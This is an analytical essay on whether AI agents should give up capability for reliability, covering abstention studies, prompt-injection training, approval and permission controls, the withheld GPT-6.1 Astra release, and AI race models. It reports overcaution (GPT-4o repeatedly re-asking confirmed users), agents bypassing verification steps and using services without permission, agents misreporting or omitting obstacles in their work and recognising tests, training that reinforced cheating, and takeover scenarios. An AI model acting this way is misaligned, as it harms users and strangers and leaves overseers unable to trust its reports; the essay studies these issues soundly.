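The wider results do not fit a fixed exchange of capability for caution, although that contrast suggests one. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained correctly 22 points more often than Gemini 3 Flash, while its completion rate on tasks it should have done was only about one point lower. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models became better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining. Across all models and task types, the correlation between completing tasks and abstaining correctly was negative but weak (−0.25). Each model attempted each task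 only once, and another language model judged the written responses, so small differences deserve little weight.

An agent also has to abstain before it does damage. In one test, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When a problem emerged during a task and the agent failed to abstain, a tool had already returned the warning sign in 74% of cases, and the agent carried on anyway.

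The remedy that reduces capability least is to tell the agent that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with instructions to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, but GPT-4o, which quit 58%, lost 0.31.

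A model can quit most of its tasks and lose so little helpfulness only if it was accomplishing little on them. Claude 4 Sonnet had scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness beforehand. The test also consisted entirely of requests with missing details, in simulations built to provoke failure, so it gives little indication of how much the same instruction would reduce helpfulness on ordinary work.

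In a smaller experiment that did include ordinary tasks, telling a model to be careful could greatly reduce how many it completed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones, such as deleting a database with the user's explicit approval. A general instruction to be careful raised the share of hazards that GPT-4o blocked from 53% to 83%. But the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 79% to 4% (one of 24), because it kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. With the same instruction, GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models blocked more hazards and also completed more safe tasks.

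The researchers then moved the decision outside the agent. Before each tool ran, software checked that the required information was present and that the system was in the expected state, and a separate model checked whether the user had authorised the action. With these checks, GPT-4o blocked 90% of hazards and completed 92% of the safe tasks. All seven models blocked more hazards than they had with no safeguards, and six also completed more safe tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 75%. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each counts for about four percentage points, but GPT-4o's drop and recovery are far too large to be explained by that.

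### Approval, permissions, repeated runs and fixed code

Requiring a person to approve every action leaves the agent able to attempt any action, but uses the labour the agent was supposed to save. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost as review time multiplied by the reviewer's hourly wage. At $30 an hour and two minutes per review, checking 100 actions costs $100. If the agent makes ten errors in those 100 actions and the reviewer catches them all, review saves money only when the average error costs more than $10. If the reviewer catches half, the average error must cost more than $20. The agent also has to wait for approval, and the delay may cost more than the wages if it works overnight.

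Asking for approval only before consequential actions reduces an agent's capability less than asking before every action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the organisation using the agent decide in advance which tools need approval, so that the model does not have to judge which actions are sensitive. Each request should name the exact action and its effects, because people may click through a vague warning. A stricter check on whether the user has consented blocks more unauthorised actions but also rejects more legitimate ones, and no single setting suits every use.

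Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't require a reviewer. An agent without access to a delete command cannot use it to delete the wrong file, but it also cannot do legitimate tasks that need the command, so the loss depends on how many such tasks there are. The results from Liu and colleagues suggest that agents usually handle such limits well. They did best on pairs in which the abstention task lacked a necessary tool, getting both tasks right 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the evidence conflicted. A missing permission will therefore often lead to a clear refusal rather than a botched attempt. But agents may also look for a way around the limit. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to bypass a required verification step. Blocking every alternative would remove more of the agent's legitimate uses.

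Running a task several times takes extra computing power. The table shows the results per 100 yes-or-no decisions for an agent that has an 80% chance of being right and whose errors are independent. It doesn't count the computing power for the extra runs or the burden of handing decisions back.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Handed back | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 | −100 |
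| Majority of three runs | 89.6 | 10.4 | 0 | 79.2 | −4 |
| Act only if all three agree | 51.2 | 0.8 | 48 | 50.4 | 44 |

Taking the majority answer from three runs increases both reliability and completed work, but uses three times the computing. Requiring all three to agree removes nearly all errors but hands back almost half the decisions. Neither method helps if the agent makes the same mistakes every time, because both would accept three identical wrong answers. The high agreement between repeated runs in METR's data suggests that real agents would see smaller gains than those in the table. If the agent is right less than half the time, majority voting makes its results worse. The runs must also take place before anything irreversible happens.

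Fixed code avoids the variation between runs. In an October 2026 Observer article, the accounting software company Campfire said it increasingly has a model write a program that categorises transactions by set rules, rather than asking the model to categorise each one, which might produce different answers for the same taxi fare. The program gives the same result for the same data every time, and staff can test it before use. It can still contain a mistake, which it will repeat on every matching transaction. Campfire also gives up the model's ability to judge unusual cases. That loss is small in bookkeeping but large in work with many exceptions.

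Campfire also narrowed the model itself. It said a small open model trained for accounting was slightly more accurate on its tasks than leading commercial models, at about 2% of the running cost. The company sells the product and did not publish the tests behind these figures. If the figures are right, Campfire gave up generality, which its customers may not have needed.

### The alignment tax

Training against unwanted behaviour can weaken skills that the developer wanted to keep. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's performance on harmless reasoning problems after safety training, or zero if performance did not fall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, but experiments should determine whether the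 loss is inevitable.

Askell and colleagues first studied this tradeoff in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The 2025 survey reports that Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced the loss more than the other remedies they tried. Huang and colleagues then trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general capabilities more.

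For agents, the largest reported capability losses come from training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or email. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small open models with and without this training on 97 harmless tasks. They added phrases resembling attacks to some tool outputs, but included no real attacks.

| Model | Training against prompt injection | Completion rate |
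|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 1.0% |

Li and Zhao conclude that this kind of training systematically destroys an agent's competence, but their own figures are more varied. With SecAlign, Llama's completion rate fell by 23 points and Mistral's by almost 50. With Meta's version, the drop was only one point, though the comparison was with a slightly older base model. The completion rate is also a loose measure. In every row of their results, the completion rate and the share of runs that hit the ten-step limit add up to 100%, so the rate appears to include any run that ended in time, whether or not the work was correct. This would explain how Llama with StruQ could produce an invalid first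 action on 69% of tasks and still complete 80% of them.

The models that lost capability did not always become more secure. On a separate set of difficult attacks, Llama 3 refused 83% without SecAlign training and 27% with it. Some of these attacks, such as a harmful request presented as research for a novel, differed from the hidden instructions that the training was meant to counter. But the models trained with StruQ and SecAlign also refused 25% to 71% of harmless technical documents. Li and Zhao attribute this to the models learning to react to words such as "bypass" instead of recognising attacks. All the models were small and several generations behind the frontier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial agents.

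Other training has made models more reliable with little or no loss of capability. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark from which Li and Zhao took their 97 tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 24.9% to 31.8%. The margins of error for the completion rates overlap, so the gain is uncertain, but there was no sign of a loss. A further round of training stopped every attack in the test but lowered task completion to 28.2%.

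A small measured loss of capability can also reflect the choice of test. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that safety training changed four small models' scores on four general benchmarks by between −3.7 and +3.0 points. Their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points. None of these benchmarks requires an agent to use tools over many steps, so they could not have detected the kind of failure that Li and Zhao reported.

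### When reliability and capability improve together

A safeguard reduces capability only when it stops attempts that would have succeeded. Agent Y's caution stopped nine of X's ten failures but also 15 of X's 90 successes, and a more selective safeguard would have stopped fewer of those successes. With GPT-4o in *Designing for Doubt*, the general warning applied to every action and blocked almost all legitimate work, while the specific checks blocked only actions that were missing a requirement.

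Safeguards can also help an agent complete more work if they prevent or correct errors that would otherwise build up over a long task. A safeguard that ends the task when it detects an error avoids harm but leaves the work unfinished.

How much capability a model loses in safety training depends largely on what the examples teach it. If attacks in the training data share obvious words or formats, a model can score well by avoiding anything similar, including normal tool use. Researchers have tried to reduce the loss by improving the safety examples or by freezing the parts of the model most important for reasoning, but the 2025 survey found that a slight loss usually remained. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

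Some reliability improvements need no retraining. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found that agents were more likely to handle harmful requests safely after completing a few ordinary tasks in the same session. Across seven open models, the share handled safely rose by 9 to 52 percentage points after 20 such tasks. Sun and colleagues recommend a warm-up of five to ten tasks and report no loss on two tests of tool use. The warm-up does use some computing, and many failures remained. Llama 3.1 8B went from handling 6% of harmful requests safely to 58%, which means it still mishandled about four in ten.

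Some kinds of reliability may also lag because developers have not trained for them. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the Princeton researchers, interprets recent gains in calibration and safety as the result of deliberate effort, and slow progress in consistency and discrimination as a sign that developers have not yet targeted them. This is an inference, since the results do not show what developers trained for. If it is correct, developers may be able to improve some kinds of reliability through engineering effort alone, without giving up capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add to their existing training and does little harm to general capabilities. Its own method, which adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, had only a marginal effect on those capabilities.

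## The argument for accepting that cost, and the objections

Some safeguards make an agent more dependable at almost no cost, and nobody needs persuading to adopt those. The dispute is over safeguards that leave the agent able to do less. The case for accepting that loss has four premises:

1. Agents act, so some of their failures cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Reliability does not arrive automatically as models become more capable.
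3. For many uses, the harm avoided is worth more than the capability lost.
4. Competition alone supplies too little reliability, because benchmarks reward peak performance and third parties bear part of the harm.

If all four hold, developers should give up some capability for reliability, and should go further than their customers would pay them to.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A chatbot's mistake usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent can cause harm directly. Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California calls this risk "operational rather than merely informational" in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*.

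One objection is that mistakes become permanent mainly because of the access people give an agent. A company that keeps backups, denies the agent permission to delete and approves every payment can prevent or reverse most errors, even if the model is erratic. Kejriwal himself concludes that permissions and human approval matter more for safety than the model's raw capability.

That is a good reason to try these controls first, but they also reduce what the agent can do, and some harm cannot be undone. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites. Deleting such a post does not remove the copies other people have made. The first premise therefore holds for only part of what agents do, and it gives no reason to restrict an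 agent that edits documents in a folder that keeps every earlier version.

### Whether better models will be reliable anyway

The Princeton tests found that reliability had risen much less than accuracy. In *AI's Reliability Gap*, published in Arachne Mag, Nathan Witkin argues that the gap will probably last. He lists ten recent benchmarks of realistic work as evidence that it is wide now, and for four of them he gives both a stricter and a more lenient result.

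| Benchmark | Agent | Lenient result | Stricter result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxBench (tax work) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 78% on one attempt | 29% on all five attempts |
| τ-bench Banking (customer support) | GPT-5.5 | 37% on one attempt | 21% on all four attempts |
| SusVibes (programming) | Cursor with Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% for working code | 29% for secure code |
| Human-in-Loop-Bench (programming and databases) | All models tested at launch | 75–89% with full information | 4–24% with information missing |

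These gaps have different causes. If GPT-5.5 had a 37% chance of success on every banking task, it would succeed four times in a row on only 2% of them. It did so on 21%, so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and seldom on the others. Most of its shortfall is a lack of capability. The tax result is what a 78% chance on every task would produce (0.78^5 is 29%), which suggests that failures could occur on any task, unless somebody calculated the figure from the average instead of measuring it. The test with missing information is the best evidence for Witkin's view, because the models could do the work and could have asked a simulated user for what was missing, but usually didn't ask.

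Witkin also points out that scores on τ-bench Banking and on FACTS, a test of factual accuracy, have grown more slowly than scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of many capability tests. But the index includes τ-bench Banking, and his charts use success on a single attempt. The charts suggest that models improve more slowly at realistic work than at standard tests, which is not quite the same as remaining unreliable. He thinks the gap arises because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, while much office work has no agreed right answer. He concedes that nobody can forecast reliability with confidence.

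The obvious objection is that the next model may fix the failures, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the table, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in the same announcement, OpenAI credited deliberate alignment work, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The next version of Astra lost some of that improvement.

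A reader of Witkin's essay suggested another route to reliability, managing unreliable AI the way software companies manage unreliable people. Separate models would write the specification, write the code, test it and review it. This could work to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but the reader thought that automating a developer's whole workflow could double what the developer costs. Both routes take deliberate spending, which supports the second premise but leaves open whether reliability requires giving up capability or only spending more money.

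### Supervised work and the cost of waiting

Nobody has a good estimate of the harm that more reliable agents would prevent. Built In cites an EY survey in which almost all large companies that had introduced AI reported some financial loss, $4.4 billion in total. That figure includes losses from compliance problems and bias as well as flawed outputs, and it excludes any gains from AI.

Supervised work, such as coding where the user reads and tests every change, is the clearest exception to the third premise. The Princeton researchers' Holistic Agent Leaderboard recommends that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before deploying an agent, and raise those minimums as agents act more independently.

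However, supervision also has drawbacks. Witkin cites a study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026), in which coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Checking the extra code may explain part of the gap, although developers also need time to decide what to build, which faster coding does not reduce. Reviewers can also miss faults they are not looking for, and the SusVibes results suggest that much working code is insecure.

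People may also become less able to review AI's work. Social Europe's *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* argues that institutions using AI will cut junior posts first, because AI can most easily match the output of junior staff. In those posts, people learn the judgement they later need to catch mistakes that are stated confidently. Airlines deal with a similar problem by having pilots keep flying by hand. If the essay is right, supervised work tolerates errors today partly because people learned the necessary skills before they had AI tools.

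Waiting for reliability can do harm. According to a 2017 RAND Corporation report described by Semafor, releasing self-driving cars once they are slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are far better. In the threshold for acting, (c − h)/(b + c), h is the loss from handing a task back, which is high if the person who gets it back is likely to do it badly. With b = 1 and c = 9, the agent needs a 90% chance of success when h is zero but only 50% when h is 4. RAND's comparison assumes a car that already drives better than humans, so it is an argument against demanding perfection, not for releasing an agent that does worse than the people it replaces.

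In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) uses the self-driving company Waymo to show that reliability can come first and capability later. In Skorburg's account, Waymo began with safety drivers in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and good weather. Because the cars were reliable there, Waymo could put them on real roads, and the data they collected helped it train models for harder conditions. By June 2026 the cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks AI companies have done roughly the opposite, releasing highly capable agents whose reliability lags behind.

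On this account, Waymo's main sacrifice for reliability was time, more than a decade of it. A Waymo vice president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying such cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, though a company with a long head start has an interest in saying so. Fencing did not remove every fault. Semafor mentions a recall of more than 1,200 Waymo vehicles after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The method may also transfer poorly to office work. Crashes are easy to count, but a misleading paragraph in a report may never be noticed, so a company would find it harder to know when to widen the fence.

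### What buyers and courts already do

Developers compete for high benchmark scores, and those scores mostly measure what a model can do at its best. Witkin points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used summary of model progress, takes each model's highest score on every benchmark. None of the benchmarks in it reports how often a model succeeds on every attempt at a task.

The harm to third parties is a more basic problem, because even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay to prevent it. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the buyer, handing a task back is worth 0, and a failure does 9 units of harm, 4 to the buyer and 5 to third parties. The buyer will want the agent to act whenever its chance of success is above 80%. If the buyer also counted the harm to third parties, the threshold would be 90%. On a task with an 85% chance of success, the buyer gains 0.25 on average,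 while the buyer and third parties together lose 0.5.

But buyers do want dependable products. Jason Droege, the chief executive of Scale AI, told Axios (2026) that customers ask for reliability most, and that some held back from AI products that usually worked beautifully but could make huge mistakes. He sells a remedy for this, but there is independent evidence too. In a 2026 study of people who build agents, which Skorburg and Witkin both cite, Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed agents they could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The companies using these agents had already given up autonomy to get reliability. Some companies stop using a bad product, as Starbucks did with an AI system that miscounted its stock, according to *Why Isn’t AI Replacing More Workers?* from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill.

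Customers need time to leave a supplier, which weakens the threat of losing them. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Among those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and 13% found it almost effortless. Still, nearly half had switched, so a developer with an unreliable model can expect to lose customers eventually.

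Liability attaches a financial cost to some of the remaining harm. Banyan Hill describes a franchisee with 111 restaurants that is suing Pizza Hut for more than $100 million over AI delivery software it had to adopt. Pizza Hut disputes the claim. The franchisee knows whom to sue and can use its own sales as evidence, but someone whose photograph an agent has posted online would have to discover the post, trace the agent and prove a loss.

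The fourth premise is therefore strongest for harm to strangers and weakest for mistakes that a paying customer can see. One reason for developers in particular to bear some of the cost is that a buyer can take away an agent's permissions but can do much less about a model that misreports its own work.

### Acemoglu's alternative

The economist Daron Acemoglu accepts that current agents are dangerously unreliable but blames how companies optimise them. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 column in The Korea Times, he compares them to a car with an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes. He argues that companies improved the engine because extra computing power improves it easily, and that reinforcement learning then pushed the models towards narrow targets such as task completion and user approval, which produced cheating, overconfidence and flattery.

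In Acemoglu's account, developers train one large model in turn on coding, legal work and mathematics, and each round changes the same weights. He suspects that the model overfits to each target and that this distorts its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He recommends simpler targets that are harder to game, and applications confined to one field, with measures carefully calibrated to that field. If a model does only legal work, a quirk it picked up from legal training should not cause trouble in other fields.

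If Acemoglu is right, the second premise is too weak, because training for capability may make a model less reliable. He would also make a different trade, giving up breadth for reliability while keeping skill within each field. For many businesses that would be a small loss, as it was for the accounting company Campfire.

Acemoglu's diagnosis has better support than the remedy of confining models to one field. OpenAI's own review of a 2026 training run found that the training had reinforced cheating, as he would expect, though he says nobody can know whether the overfitting he describes takes place. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were already working within one field, on a cybersecurity test with a clear score. Confining them to cybersecurity would not have prevented the break-in, but a score that was harder to game might have.

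### Dependable agents with the wrong aim

An agent can do exactly what its operator wants, every time, and still do harm. Ben Colman, who runs the security company Reality Defender, told PYMNTS that autonomous agents already file insurance claims, forge the supporting paperwork and pass voice checks on the follow-up call. Consistency and good judgement about when to stop would make such an agent better at fraud. Training might also give an agent an aim that nobody intended, which it would pursue more effectively if it were dependable.

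Skorburg argues that unreliability currently protects people for this reason. He considers four ways AI systems might take over: making themselves indispensable to officials and manipulating them, running a criminal enterprise undetected for months or years, behaving well for a long time until robots can do without human supply chains, and compromising every computer on Earth at once. All four need agents that can sustain a difficult plan, and he says that reliability in the areas that matter for this has improved much more slowly than capability. He therefore does not worry much about a sudden takeover, "for now anyway". Witkin similarly argues that systems unable to do office work dependably will not carry out the thousands or millions of precise steps that a takeover would need.

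Skorburg's inference depends on failures setting the agent back. If an operation had a 1% chance of discovery each day, it would have about a 3% chance of lasting a year. But if 100 such operations ran independently, the chance that at least one would last the year is about 92%. An attacker that can keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed, and the chance of that is already high for many tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreliable, but there were hundreds of them. Skorburg's case is stronger if each failure alerts defenders, because the attempts are then no longer independent. Also, the reliability tests he cites covered customer service, web research and office work, which are very different from manipulating officials.

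People would also hand more over to reliable agents. As agents become dependable, Skorburg expects organisations to rebuild their work around them in ways they cannot easily reverse. He borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's term "accumulative" risk for small disruptions that build up and gradually weaken a society's resilience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a related worry, "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over more and more decisions until people only approve what it proposes. This could happen without any agent malfunctioning, whereas an unreliable agent at least gives people a reason to keep doing the work themselves.

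These arguments count against some kinds of reliability much more than others. The ability to carry out a long plan without mistakes makes an agent more useful to its owner, but also more dangerous if its aims are bad. Stopping at the limits of its authority, reporting honestly what it has done and handing back doubtful tasks make an agent easier to oversee whatever its aims, provided it also does these things when nobody is testing it. The case for giving up capability is therefore much stronger for this second kind of reliability. Even this kind does not prevent the slower loss of control, since people will give more responsibility to an agent that behaves well.

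### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October 2026. On September 28 it said it would hold the model back but still release GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the update was better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the work was done, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it also carried on without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, and was less reliable in explaining what it had done.

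Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Training that rewards an agent for pushing past obstacles could also teach it to push past limits, so the improvement and the overreach may have had the same cause. OpenAI had not established this when it announced the decision, and said it would look for the cause.

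The decision concerned both reliability and safety. A customer who cannot trust an agent's account of its work has to check all of it, which is a defect in the product even if nobody else is harmed. Using outside services without permission can harm strangers, so it is also a safety problem. OpenAI presented both faults as failures to meet its safety and alignment standards. But a company that cared only about its customers might have withheld the same model, so the decision is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up to protect anyone else.

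The cancellation also doesn't show what competition alone would have produced, because OpenAI was under political and legal pressure too. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. OpenAI said the decision was separate from its pause in training the week before.

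The main drawback was probably delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, roughly two and a half to seven weeks earlier. OpenAI also kept the base model for later GPT-6 versions, Engadget reported, so the pretraining was not wasted. In the meantime, customers went without a model that wrote better and needed less help with complicated jobs. Many may not have noticed. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers were not using the most advanced models.

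It is less clear how much the delay improved reliability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The card's comparison is with the older GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on the withheld model.

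thezvi argues that similar scores from a stronger model mean OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible, because the same rate of misbehaviour can do more damage when the model is more capable, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

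Users may notice that the model acts less autonomously. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. For work that should run unattended, OpenAI advises developers to tell the model which decisions need the user, let it make reasonable, reversible assumptions, and have it check before doing anything destructive. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and keep working on whatever does not depend on the answer.

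## Whether slowing down makes anyone safer when rivals continue

OpenAI kept a faulty agent away from its own customers by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, regardless of what other developers were doing. The benefit of delaying more capable models also depends on what rivals do. If a careful developer waits and a less careful one reaches the same capability first, the delay may leave everyone worse off.

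### What the extra time is for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He thought an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. He distinguished this from stopping, since companies would keep training models but take adequate time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Altman publicly agreed the same day, September 12, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted companies to use the time to run their operations better, test more, and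 work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing reduces safety. A developer's safety range is the highest capability it can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier is the highest it has reached. The developer is safe as long as its safety range is above its frontier. Racing shortens the time AI systems spend at each level of capability, so researchers make less safety progress before systems reach the next level.

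A delay reduces risk in this way only if safety work advances during it and less careful developers don't use the time to build what the careful one put off.

### How much capability a delay holds back

If the time horizon of the best agents doubles every four months, delaying all progress by d months divides the horizon on any later date by 2^(d/4). The last column of the table uses the longer doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found in data up to early 2025.

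| Delay | Doublings lost at four months each | Factor at four months | Factor at 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Six weeks | 0.35 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 90 days | 0.74 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| One year | 3 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Two years | 6 | 64 | 12 |

Anthropic is delaying pretraining by at least six weeks and bars a new model from capability research for 14 days. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of up to 90 days before companies use a much more capable model to improve future ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A six-week delay would reduce a model's horizon on a given date from ten hours to just under eight. Anthropic would have to repeat the delay about nine times to gain even one year.

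The table's figures are for a complete stop in progress, so they probably overstate the effect of the six weeks, during which Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The figure for 14 days overstates the loss even more, since researchers can keep using the previous model. As a hypothetical example, if a new model made research 20% faster, two weeks without it would set research back by a little over two days, a factor of about 1.01.

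The effect could also be larger. The employees who moved to safety work will probably stay away from capability research for longer than six weeks, and Amodei said the delay might continue if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Each week of delay would also have a larger effect if progress sped up. If AI's contribution to research cut the doubling time to two months, a six-week delay would hold the horizon back by a factor of 1.6.

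### How long one developer can hold back the frontier

These figures describe one company's models, but the danger to the public depends on the most capable models anywhere. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead and its rivals neither speed up nor slow down. If it pauses for six weeks, it stays ahead and the frontier advances six weeks late. If it pauses for six months, a rival catches up after three months and takes the lead, so the frontier is delayed by only three months. Pausing may still make a developer's own models safer, but a developer acting alone cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead, and one in second place cannot delay it at all.

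A report summarised by Fudan University made a similar case against acting alone. It argued that a laboratory that stopped while competitors advanced would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore proposed a pause that would begin only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries accepted the same conditions and others could verify it.

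A leader may still have selfish reasons to wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. If the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

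Under pacing, a firm that is ahead develops up to a chosen distance beyond the threshold and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The firm that is behind races throughout. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. In this model, then, a leader can benefit from stopping even though its rival continues.

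But the firms count only their own profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Two firms that start level at the threshold both earn more by advancing only as fast as safety does than by racing forever if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if a year of joint full-speed progress would raise each firm's profit by 6% and safety advanced half as fast as capability, the cutoff would be 3% a year. At a 2% yearly risk, both firms would earn more by racing, though few other people would accept that risk.

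Risk in the model also depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, so if an AI system is already too capable, a pause does not make it safe until safety work catches up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in equilibrium, but racing remains stable if the risk is low enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

### Close rivals and what they know about each other

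The best-known model of an AI race gives less reason for hope. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) assumes that the first powerful AI will transform the world, so every team wants to finish first and may neglect safety to do it. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and s is the chance that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams; a disaster leaves everyone with nothing (EA Forum, *AI race*).

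Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will hold back only if s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut.

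When e is 0.5, reducing the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the safety level it allows from 60% to 20%. Adding teams raises the danger because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If μ is 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The danger is greatest when μ is small, because skill then matters less than willingness to take risks.

In the same example, with a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the leader could choose to be more careful than the race allows. If it insisted on 80% safety instead of 60%, the follower would win with a safety level of about 50%, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 50%. If it insisted on 100%, the follower could win at about 70%, and the chance of disaster would fall to 30%. Even in this model, giving up the lead can reduce the total risk if it lets the rival take more care too.

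Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities increased the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the three cases they compared, in which teams know no team's capability, only their own, or everyone's. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must sacrifice to win.

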